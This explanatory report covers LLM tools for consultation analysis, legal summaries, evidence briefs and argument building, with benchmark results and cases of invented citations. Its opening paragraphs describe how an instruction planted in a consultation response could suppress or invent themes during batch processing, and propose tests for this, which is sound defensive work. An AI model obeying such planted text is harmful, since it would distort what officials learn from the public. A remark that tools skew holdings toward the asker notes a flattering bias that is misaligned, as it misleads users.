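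Theme generation is more exposed to planted instructions than mapping is. When the software maps one response at a time, a planted instruction can corrupt only that response's labels, so changing the overall count would take many such responses. During theme generation, the model receives a whole batch together, so one planted comment could suppress a theme in its batch or add a false one. CAT's repeated passes offer some protection because the comment is grouped with different responses each time, and other batches may still contain the suppressed theme. A majority vote during mapping offers less protection because every pass receives the same planted text.

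The Department for Transport lists tests for such attacks as continuing work and hasn't reported results. Officials could run a simple version themselves by planting a few instructions in a copy of an old consultation and checking whether the themes or counts change. They would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model or the prompts, as the department already does with its accuracy tests.

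## Summaries, chronologies and evidence briefs

Lawyers and officials also want software to write short texts that they can read instead of the originals. A lawyer preparing for trial needs a chronology of events and summaries of the depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before the trial. A minister needs a brief of a few pages, which may draw on a rapid evidence assessment, a quick review of the research on a question. Britain's Department for Business and Trade is automating these assessments because they are slow and expensive to write, according to its paper *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

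While a label such as "not responsive" is a single judgment that is right, wrong or debatable, a two-page deposition summary may contain forty separate claims, any of which could be wrong. The summary also leaves out nearly everything the witness said.

Early summarising software only selected sentences from the original. Hachey and Grover (2006), in *Extractive Summarisation of Legal Texts*, describe a system for summarising judgments of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The judgments averaged 525 sentences. One classifier labelled each sentence by its role, such as stating the facts or giving the decision, and another picked the sentences most worth keeping. Such a summary can't contain an invented sentence, but it can leave out a sentence that changes the meaning of one it includes. Hachey and Grover thought the summaries would help people choose which judgments to read,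 but found it hard to imagine software writing summaries that could replace the originals. LLMs write new sentences, so their summaries read well enough to replace the originals, but they can contain false statements.

### How software summarises a large collection

Even the filings in a single lawsuit can be very long. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) cites a 2025 case whose 14 documents are together about as long as five novels. Some LLMs have accepted a million tokens of input since 2025, which is enough for many such cases but not for a discovery collection. At only 500 tokens per document, the 45,004 documents in the Redgrave comparison would total more than 22 million tokens. The software therefore has to work in stages, and it can lose or distort information at each one.

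The software usually starts by splitting the documents into passages and retrieving those that best match the question, either by their words or by their meaning. This goes wrong when the obvious passage gives only part of the answer. Vals AI, a company that tests AI tools, asked how many lawyers had represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition. Page 2 of the transcript lists three. On page 14, two lawyers for Theranos explain that they also represent Holmes as chief executive, so the answer is five. One of the two AI tools tested got this right, but the other tool and the human lawyers did not.

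Next, an LLM summarises each passage or batch separately, so it may leave out details whose importance depends on another batch. For example, a summary may omit a lunch between two sales managers on 3 March, which looks trivial until a document in another batch shows that both their companies raised prices on 4 March.

The LLM then merges the partial summaries, often in several rounds. If one witness dated a meeting to March and another to May, the merged text may give only one date and omit the disagreement, which could be the most useful fact in the file. Merging can also introduce errors. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LLM Claude 2 did better when given one research paper at a time than when asked to combine a list of paper summaries, where it made surprising mistakes.

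Finally, the software attaches citations. It can keep them from the first stage, or it can write the text and then look for passages that resemble each sentence. The second approach is riskier because a passage on the same subject may not support the sentence. With either approach, a sentence that merges two sources may have a citation for only one.

Losses compound from stage to stage, as they do when a classifier follows a keyword search. Three stages that each preserve 90% of the important facts would together preserve about 73%.

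Dou and colleagues compared three ways of extracting 26 kinds of fact from court documents, such as the filing date and the remedies sought. GPT-4.1, given the whole case at once, had an F1 score of 0.47. A smaller model that read each case in pieces, updating its list after each one, scored 0.39. It found many of the facts, but early errors tended to stay in the list. The same small model scored 0.44 when it worked as an agent, searching the documents and choosing which pages to open. The agent made fewer false entries but missed more facts.

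Some systems cut off text that doesn't fit within a model's input limit. For models with smaller limits, Dou and colleagues removed text from the end of each document, in proportion to its length. Cutting a court ruling this way could remove the judge's order, which often comes at the end.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose that an engineer called Patel testifies as follows. Her manager, Cole, told her that a valve had passed its inspection in March, but she never saw the report. In April she warned him twice that the valve was leaking, and he told her to keep the production line running. A summary could go wrong in at least five ways:

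| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Cole told Patel on 14 March that the valve had passed." |
| Wrong attribution | "Cole testified that the valve had passed." |
| Lost qualification | "The valve passed its inspection in March." |
| Omission | An accurate account of the inspection, with nothing about April |
| Misleading emphasis | A long paragraph about the inspection, ending "Patel later mentioned a leak" |

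People make these errors too. When Vals AI asked lawyers whether a party could terminate a certain contract for breach, they correctly answered yes but left out that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the breach. All the AI tools included this qualification. Misleading emphasis is the hardest error to prove, because every sentence may be true. For example, Geist complained that Canada's official summary softened the experts' criticism.

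Omissions are the hardest errors to notice in a summary. A reader can look up an invented date, but nothing in the text points to an omission, and a fluent paragraph seems complete. To find what is missing, the reader has to go back to the source, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Citations help less than one might expect. Cameron relays Grossman's point that a citation shows that the software looked at the right document, but not that it understood the document correctly. For example, the sentence "The valve passed its inspection in March" could cite the right lines of Patel's testimony and still misstate what Patel said. A reader who checked only that those lines mention a valve, an inspection and March would miss the error.

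*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives a real example of an LLM summary that valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The cited testimony supported the amount but didn't specify life insurance. The paper's prototype checks whether a citation is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it. This citation passed the first two checks but was not sufficient.

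### How to test a summary

A tester can check each claim in a summary against the source to see whether it is accurate, then read through the source to see what the summary leaves out. Researchers call the first a test of faithfulness and the second a test of coverage.

Suppose a lawyer tests a summary of Patel's full deposition. She first splits it into single claims. "Cole told Patel that the valve had passed, but she never saw the report" contains two, since one could be true and the other false. She ends up with 40 claims, looks up each one in the transcript and finds that it fully supports 36:

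faithfulness = 36 / 40 = 90%

Before anyone ran the software, a colleague who knows the case had read the transcript and listed 25 facts that a good summary should include. The summary contains 15 of them in full, 4 in part and 6 not at all. Using the three-point scale in Farzi and colleagues' prototype, in which a fact scores 2, 1 or 0, the result is

coverage = (15 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 6 × 0) / (25 × 2) = 34 / 50 = 68%

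A summary needs both high faithfulness and high coverage. A summary of one true sentence would have a faithfulness of 100% but a coverage of perhaps 4%. Copying out the whole transcript would score 100% on both, so the tester also has to set a word limit. If the six missing facts include the April warnings, a coverage of 68% greatly overstates the summary's quality. The colleague should mark the vital facts in advance so that the lawyer can report them separately.

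For a long chronology, she could check a random sample of claims. As with set-aside documents, if she finds no errors in 59 claims, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the claims are wrong. Sampling doesn't shorten the coverage check, because somebody has to know the source well to write the list. Farzi and colleagues have an LLM write it, which saves a lot of time, but the LLM might overlook the same facts as the one that wrote the summary.

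Even a good list of categories will be incomplete. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of experts' case summaries contained facts outside the study's 26 categories, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary.

Experts also disagree about what matters. *OmitEHR* (2026) measured this disagreement for summaries of hospital records, which, like legal summaries, condense a long file into a short account that someone will rely on. Software proposed ten possible omissions in each of 25 LLM-written summaries, and two clinicians judged them independently. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. The choice of expert can therefore change a coverage score a great deal. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful.

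### What tests of legal summaries have found

Cameron argues that nothing comparable to the Redgrave study of classification exists for summaries and chronologies, although lawyers rely on them every day. He also sees no clear way to run such a study, because a chronology has no yes/no answer key. He is too pessimistic, since at least two teams had already built an answer key.

Dou and colleagues had 12 LLMs summarise 100 American lawsuits, most of them filed in 2025, each with about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of documents. They judged the results against summaries that legal experts had written for a public website, spending one to four hours on each. Software extracted 26 kinds of fact from the model's and the experts' summaries of each case and compared them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the facts in the experts' summaries, and 67% of the facts in its own summaries matched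 the experts'. It nearly always got the filing date right but scored at most 0.12 out of 1 on each of three settlement categories. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms to report, so the settlement scores are less certain.

For 10 of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit facts more often than they invent them. This is probably true, but the figures don't measure how often the models invented facts. The software compared each summary with the expert's summary, not the court documents, so a true fact that the expert had left out counted against the model. The models could have invented far fewer facts than the 33% that didn't match.

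The summaries may also have omitted facts partly because they were short. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. When software went through the cases piece by piece and filled in a list of facts, with no need to keep it short, recall was 28 points higher than the average for the five best models' summaries. The software could evidently find many of the missing facts, so asking for a longer summary might have helped. The scoring was also rough. When the best openly available model and a person listed the facts in the same summary, their lists agreed with an F1 score of only 0.69. All 12 models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

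Vals AI published a test of commercial legal tools in February 2025. Law firms supplied the documents and the facts that a good answer had to include, and an LLM checked whether the answer included each fact. Independent lawyers did the same tasks without knowing they were in a study.

| Share of required facts included | Summaries (197 facts) | Chronologies (118 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 50.3% | 80.2% |
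| CoCounsel | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% | 80.2% |
| Oliver | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Vincent AI | 58.9% | – |

The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the first three chronology scores are effectively equal. The lawyers scored poorly on summaries partly because they tended to give the shortest possible answers, and longer answers generally scored higher. The test measured whether answers included the required facts, not whether they were faithful to the source, so an invented fact did not lower a tool's score unless it contradicted a required one. Vendors could also withdraw after taking part, as LexisNexis did from the summaries and Vincent AI's maker did from the chronologies. These withdrawals may have made the remaining tools look better than the market as a whole.

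These chronologies don't much resemble the ones that trial lawyers need. Each covered a single document, while a chronology of a real dispute might draw on thousands of emails that contradict each other. Even on a document only five pages long, the average score was 78%.

Cameron's narrower point therefore still holds. Neither test gave lawyers and software the same large discovery collection and then checked the results for both false claims and omissions, which is roughly what a counterpart to the Redgrave study would have to do. Researchers also have little material for such tests. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that no public set of legal summaries with human ratings existed, so its authors made one from 30 patents. Patents are very different from witness testimony, and the newest of the six models they tested was GPT-3.5.

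### What government trials have found

The British Home Office has tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Errors in these cases could do serious harm. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in a 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers given the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, taking about a third less time. In a sample of decisions, quality was about the same with and without the tool.

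That comparison leaves out the worst summaries, because the specialists had already removed them. Some of the rest may also have had faults. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. They couldn't easily check the summaries, because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple.

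The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), was asked in Parliament how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, and replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Norris mentioned quality checks on interviews and decisions, but no specialist check of each summary like the one in the pilot. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by digital-rights campaigners, objects that omissions may affect cases in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. The asylum seeker might notice an omission without rereading the transcript, but according to a legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration-law information service, asylum seekers don't appear to be told about the summaries.

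Trials of AI in evidence reviews have mostly measured how long the work takes and what people think of it. In early 2024, Egan and colleagues had two junior researchers each review how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. The researcher with AI tools finished in 90.5 hours, and the other in 117.75. The AI-assisted draft was weaker and needed 27 hours of revision, compared with 18 for the other. The two reviews cited 38 studies between them, but only 4 appeared in both.

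Four of the six mechanisms in each review were similar, which Egan and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but one of the four matches is loose. Under "cost barriers", the human review found that larger firms are better able to absorb the cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A minister could base quite different policies on these two findings. With only one researcher on each side, we can't tell whether the tools or the people caused the differences. Two people without AI might also have chosen very different studies.

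*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial for the British Foreign Office, in which ten researchers used AI tools on 19 evidence products. Their comments on the quality of the output were 22% positive, 28% negative and 50% mixed. They were more positive about speed. Neither trial measured errors per claim, so officials still don't know how often a brief written this way will mislead a minister.

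### False references in government reports

Most known failures in published government documents involve false references. In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The published report contained more than a dozen fake references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling, according to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*.

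Outside readers found the errors. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that an academic, Christopher Rudge, identified them as AI inventions. A journalist also passed a welfare academic's concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, listing references to a book attributed to the scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The Australian Financial Review broke the story in August 2025. The department replaced the report on 26 September, and the new version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department's website note, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

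Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of the contract, whose total value was A$439,000 (about US$290,000). iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* gives the refund as $290,000. It appears to have used the value of the whole contract by mistake, which is easy to do with or without AI.

South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after a civil-rights group and the news site News24 questioned its bibliography. At least 6 of the 67 sources did not exist. The responsible minister said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Researchers at a German university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) gives the same counts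 for both cases and adds that ENISA later corrected some of the links.

These errors were found because they are unusually easy to check. Anyone can search for a title, and looking up 67 of them takes an hour or two. A reader would have to read the cited paper closely to notice that a brief had dropped a qualification, and would have to know the research already to notice an omission. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common. A brief in which every reference is real could be more misleading than Deloitte's report, and searching for titles would not reveal the problem.

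A careful team can also pick up a false reference from somebody else's work. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The auditors flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. It was higher in review articles, which officials are especially likely to rely on.

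Tools that search for sources seem to have reduced the problem of nonexistent references. Avis and colleagues cite two experiments by Haman and Školník. In 2023, two-thirds of the papers that ChatGPT listed for a literature review didn't exist, and the researchers advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the experiment with a version that could search the web, found it very good at identifying real and influential papers, and reversed their advice.

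## Building arguments with software

A minister who has read a summary of the evidence may still need to know how to answer a critic, and a judge wants to know why one side should win. Both need an argument, which consists of a position, sources that support it, reasons the sources apply, and replies to the obvious objections. Decades before LLMs, researchers were trying to get software to assemble arguments by translating the law into rules a program could follow.

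Bench-Capon and Staniford designed PLAID for government officers who brief a superior on a legal point, for instance to answer a letter or a parliamentary question. They had done this job themselves. To keep the prototype small, they used an invented Poor Law of 1561, under which a parish official called a beadle gives relief to anyone he considers deserving. Their example brief concerns a claim by Mary, who married Harry in 1558 and was widowed in 1582.

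PLAID searched backwards from the claim to the facts. Mary should receive relief if the beadle thinks she is deserving, he thinks so if she is known to be deserving, and she is known to be deserving if she is a widow. Each step followed a scheme for laying out arguments that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had proposed in 1958. Two of the steps looked like this:

| Part | Mary's widowhood | Mary's merit |
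|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mary is a widow | Mary is known to be deserving |
| Data | Harry married her in 1558 and died in 1582 | Mary is a widow |
| Warrant (the rule linking data to claim) | A woman whose husband has died is a widow | Widows are known to be deserving |
| Backing (the source of the rule) | A legal definition | The *Quickly* case |
| Rebuttal (an exception that would defeat the claim) | She has remarried | – |

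The officer could ask for any part, open the source behind it and choose what to include. In the example, the officer left out the step explaining the beadle's opinion, because it showed only that he was following policy. PLAID then turned the chosen steps into stilted English for the officer to tidy up.

The draft ends with the conclusion that Mary is a widow, provided that she hasn't remarried. PLAID had assumed she hadn't because it found no record of a second marriage, and programs of this kind treat a missing record as if the event never happened. Because the draft included the condition, the officer's superior could see what still needed checking.

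PLAID's one large gap as a briefing tool was that it couldn't yet produce arguments against a claim, so the officer would have had to work out alone what Mary's opponents might say.

### Arguing from precedents

An earlier program, HYPO, produced arguments for both sides in American trade secret disputes. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built it in the 1980s. In the 1990s Vincent Aleven built a successor, CATO, to teach law students. CATO described each case by marking which of 26 factors were present, and each factor favoured one side.

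Suppose a bakery sues a supplier for copying its secret recipe, and the program knows two earlier cases, about a brewery and a toymaker:

| Factor | Favours | Bakery | Brewery | Toymaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner took security measures | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant agreed to keep the secret | Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Owner | No | Yes | No |
| Owner told outsiders | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
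| Winner | | ? | Owner | Defendant |

The argument then has three moves:

1. The bakery cites the brewery case. Both owners took security measures, both defendants agreed to keep the secret, and the brewery won.
2. The supplier distinguishes that case, because the brewery's rival had bribed an employee and the brewery had told no outsiders. It then counters with the toymaker, who had told outsiders and lost.
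3. The bakery distinguishes the toymaker's case, because the defendant there had never agreed to keep the secret.

HYPO compared precedents by the factors they shared with the new case. The brewery case shares the security measures and the agreement, while the toymaker's case shares the security measures and the outsiders. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so neither precedent is more "on point". If the bakery found a third case with all three factors in which the owner had won, that case would outrank both.

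CATO grouped factors under broader ideas, so it could also play down a difference between cases. If the supplier had lied to get the recipe, the bakery could reply that lying and bribery are both dishonest, so the absence of a bribe hardly matters. A good advocate does the same. Students could see which similarity the reply relied on.

### Working out which arguments stand

Replies to replies soon become hard to follow. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to settle them that ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which ones attack which. Take three arguments about Mary:

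- A: Mary should receive relief, because she is a widow.
- B: Mary is no longer a widow, because the register shows that she remarried in 1590.
- C: The 1590 entry is about a different Mary.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The most cautious of Dung's rules accepts every argument that has no attacker, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that are left. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, meaning that for every attacker of such an argument, some member of S attacks that attacker. Starting from the empty set:

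F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {A, C}

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The set has stopped growing, so A and C stand and B falls.

Now suppose someone adds D, that the signature on the 1590 entry is Mary's. C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious rule accepts none. A bolder rule selects the largest sets that have no internal conflict and defend all their members, which here are {A, C} and {B, D}. This result is useful to an official because it shows that Mary's whole claim depends on whose signature is in the register.

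A person can check this calculation by hand, and the same diagram always gives the same answer. But the calculation doesn't test whether any of the arguments is true. If somebody had made C up and nobody had attacked it, C would still have won.

### Why hand-coding held these systems back

PLAID needed 27 rules to describe a tiny, imaginary law. HYPO had about 30 cases and CATO about 150, and a person had to read and code every one. Real statutes contain thousands of provisions, which legislatures keep amending, and courts add new decisions every day. Few law firms or ministries would have paid for that much coding just for a first draft.

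The coding also involved legal judgment. Someone had to decide whether keeping a recipe in a locked drawer counts as a security measure, which may be what the two sides disagree about. If the coder entered "yes", an otherwise flawless argument could depend on a debatable choice that the reader never saw. An advocate also could not use a new kind of argument until someone had added a factor for it, much as officials can't count a consultation theme that isn't on their list.

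### How an LLM tool builds an argument

LLMs removed most of this work, because they take ordinary text as input. Products differ, but they usually go through some version of these steps:

1. **Find authorities.** The software turns the question into searches of a legal database and retrieves the statutes and decisions that match best.
2. **Extract propositions.** An LLM goes through each decision and notes what the court held, ideally with the passage that shows it.
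3. **Draft.** An LLM arranges the propositions into an argument and applies them to the facts.
4. **Check the citations.** Software looks up whether each case exists and whether a later court has overturned it.
5. **Look for counterarguments.** An LLM argues the other side, and the lawyer revises the draft.

OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes one such product, which combines the model GPT-6.2 Astra with a search index of more than 310 million web addresses and with instructions for researching a question, weighing the authorities and writing the answer.

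A tool that drafts from the model alone, without first searching for cases, is the most likely to invent them. Citations follow the same pattern of names, volume and page, so a model can easily produce one that looks right. Searching first helps a good deal, but the model can still misstate a decision the search found.

Only part of the fourth step is easy to automate. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the point. A failed match also does not prove that a case is fake. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that many American opinions are available only behind paywalls, and some not even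 there. Checking is easier in Canada, where a free database covers most court opinions.

### A test on Supreme Court briefs

*BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three parts of building a legal argument, using about 3,700 briefs to the US Supreme Court. The headings in a brief are short statements of its arguments, so the table of contents shows the structure of the whole case. The models had to write a heading for a section, supply a heading missing from the table of contents, and find a precedent that the researchers had removed from the text.

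When the researchers marked the gap in the table of contents, another LLM gave GPT-4o's headings an average score of 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' own headings 3.9. The researchers had tried human experts as scorers, but their ratings were inconsistent and some of the experts seemed to have used AI. One of the researchers assessed the ratings without being told whose they were, and gave the LLM's ratings an average of 4.9 out of 5 and the human experts' ratings averages from 3.1 to 4.3. This is some evidence that the LLM's scores are reliable, but it depends on one person's judgment, and an LLM may favor headings written by LLMs.

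The models did much worse when they weren't shown where a heading was missing. The researchers removed one heading from each of 100 tables of contents, renumbered the rest and asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, what to add and where. It put 18 of the missing headings in the right place, and those scored an average of 2.8 out of 5. It found only one of the 16 missing subheadings.

The same model scored perfectly at detecting that something was missing, but every table in the sample seems to have had a heading removed, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done equally well.

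The 18% may understate how useful a model is. A model might suggest a good argument that the brief's writers hadn't thought of, and the test would count it as a miss unless the model also suggested the removed heading. No lawyers attempted the task, so we don't know what a good human score would be. Still, the gap between the two versions of the test matters in practice, because a lawyer who already knows which argument is missing needs much less help than one who doesn't.

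For the third task, the software had to search 24,525 cases for the precedent removed from a brief. The best method used a search model that the researchers had trained on other briefs, and a second model that reordered the results. It ranked the right case first 13.7% of the time, in the top five 31.5% of the time, and in the top hundred 58.5% of the time. For about two in five citations, a lawyer could have read all hundred suggestions without finding the case that the original brief cited.

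In over 75% of the 80 failed searches that the researchers examined, the two best methods had both still found at least one case on a similar topic. Such a case might do just as well, or it might come from a court whose decisions don't bind the judge.

### What newer models can do

The main tests of 2026 require complete pieces of legal work rather than a single heading, so they can't measure how far the 18% has risen. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) applies an "all-pass" standard, under which an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list.

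Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. On 19 November 2026 the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, fully completed 27.1% of the tasks and met 96.3% of the individual requirements, including 96.2% of those in litigation. It took about half an hour and cost $10.55 per task.

These two figures are compatible because small failures add up. If a task had 35 requirements and a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently, the chance of meeting them all would be

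0.963³⁵ = 0.27

or 27%. A lawyer who receives such a draft probably has only one or two things to fix, but has to find them first.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a separate version of the test, also with 120 tasks. OpenAI's legal product leads on that version with 20.8%, while the same model scores 15.0% without the legal search index and instructions. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Progress has been quick on Harvey's own version, where OpenAI reports 4.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

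The closest successor to the missing-argument test is Harvey's test of AI-written briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The models of 2025 had been tested on headings. The best models of 2026 can draft the whole brief, but they still sometimes leave out an argument that the client needs. The omission is now in a polished document, and Hicks thinks that catching it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

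### How often research tools are wrong

Legal publishers began selling LLM research tools in 2023. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a study by researchers at Stanford, quotes several of their promises, including LexisNexis's claim of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read closely, the claim means only that the linked cases exist. The researchers also counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that didn't support what it said. In their 2024 tests, the specialised tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

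Those products have changed a lot since then. In July 2025 Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. In the resulting report, *VLAIR*, the AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products scored 78% to 81%.

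The lawyers' answers were shorter and often lost marks for incompleteness, as in the company's earlier test of summaries. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where context and judgment mattered. The study also didn't test finding sources for a particular position, which is the task someone building an argument most needs help with. A correct answer about what the law is can still omit every source that would help the client.

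By November 2026, OpenAI's legal product had passed every check on 112 of 208 questions (53.8%) in another Vals AI test, up from about 46% in September. Counting partial credit, it earned 90.9% of the available points. An answer could fail this test by leaving out one required point, so comparing the 53.8% with the Stanford figures does not show that tools have got worse.

Artificial Analysis counts unsupported claims that could mislead a reader on an important point. OpenAI's product averaged 0.03 per task, or about four across the 120 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model from another company, averaged 0.59, or about 71. OpenAI's statement that its product made no such errors on tasks where it received full marks adds no information, because by OpenAI's own description an answer with one of these errors can't receive full marks. The test compares claims with documents supplied with each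 task, so it doesn't show how often a tool doing legal research would misstate a case it had to find itself.

### Invented cases and false holdings

In January 2026 a New York appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had cited at least 23 invented cases. His client, Jean LeTennier, had defaulted on a mortgage and was trying to overturn the foreclosure. According to Justice Fisher (2026) in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, LeTennier's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. After the bank pointed this out, the lawyer called the citations formatting errors, promised corrections and opposed a penalty with a filing that cited more fake cases. More than half of the 23 came after the bank's warning.

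The court also found invented cases in an earlier motion that had already been granted. Nobody had noticed them at the time, which suggests that published decisions reveal only some of the fakes.

One of the invented cases was "Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan", which supposedly clarified the rule on which the appeal depended. The citation led to an Illinois case with a different name, so anyone who looked it up would have found the problem within minutes. A harder error to catch was the lawyer's use of a real case, *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo*, which he cited for the holding that a foreclosure is void if the trust behind it was not properly formed. The court had held the opposite, but a tool that checks only whether cases exist would have missed the error.

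The lawyer, who admitted using AI, estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a later case in the state, decided in June 2026, in which the lawyer for a plaintiff who tripped on a loose brick submitted a brief that relied on three nonexistent cases.

A model can't be relied on to correct its own work. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations. He still granted part of the motion, so a brief with fabricated support can also contain a sound argument.

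The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known count of such cases. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The barrister Lee separately counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

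The total keeps rising, but new cases are becoming less frequent:

| 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

At the latest pace, the final quarter would end with about 200 decisions. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Part of the recent drop may disappear as he finds more decisions from those weeks, but the fall between the first and third quarters looks real. That fall may also be better evidence about invented cases than about false holdings, which are harder to spot.

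Charlotin thinks the number is small, all things considered, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many filings people now write with AI. He also says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't try to track every fake citation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives reasons to expect an undercount: courts miss some fakes, they don't always mention the ones they notice, and most of their decisions come from state trial courts, where researchers can't easily find them. The database is good evidence that the problem persists, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

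### One-sided selection

An argument can mislead through its choice of cases, even if every case is real and every holding is accurate. Fisher notes that AI tools often misstate holdings in favour of the person asking. The same bias can affect which cases a tool finds. A lawyer who asks for decisions showing that a foreclosure is void will get the closest matches to that request, and a decision that upheld a foreclosure on similar facts may rank too low to appear.

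Advocates are supposed to take a side, so a one-sided brief isn't always bad, though the lawyer still needs to know what the other side will cite. But a minister whose officials send only the case in favour of a policy may mistake it for a neutral account. An LLM tool can have the same gap here as PLAID, but PLAID's designers described theirs.

Models can also err against the user. In Harvey's test, they gave up points needlessly, which would hurt the client, so allowing for optimism in a draft isn't enough.

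A user can check an argument by having the software argue the opposite case in a separate session, then comparing the authorities cited in the two drafts. OpenAI describes a competition lawyer who gives its product an interpretation of a statute and asks it to argue the other side, using legislative history, court decisions and versions of the law in other languages. Any important case that appears in only one draft is worth checking. If both sessions use the same search index, however, a case missing from the index will be missing from both drafts.

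### Joining LLMs to explicit arguments

The older systems showed every step of their reasoning, but people had to code the law first. LLMs don't need this, but their reasoning can be hard to follow. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* tested 2025 models on finance and law questions and found that the models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Several researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by having an LLM fill in a structure that a person or a simple program can check.

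In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025), Ashley, who built HYPO, worked with Zhang, Gray and Savelka to test LLMs on trade-secret cases. They gave the models the factors of a new case and two precedents, and asked for the three moves of citing, countering and replying. Other software then compared the factors in each argument with those in the cases. The models rarely invented a factor, with accuracy above 90%, but they often left out relevant ones. When the new case shared no factors with the precedents, the models were supposed to stop, but most produced an argument anyway. A lawyer could easily miss that mistake in fluent prose, but can see it at once with a list of the factors beside the argument.

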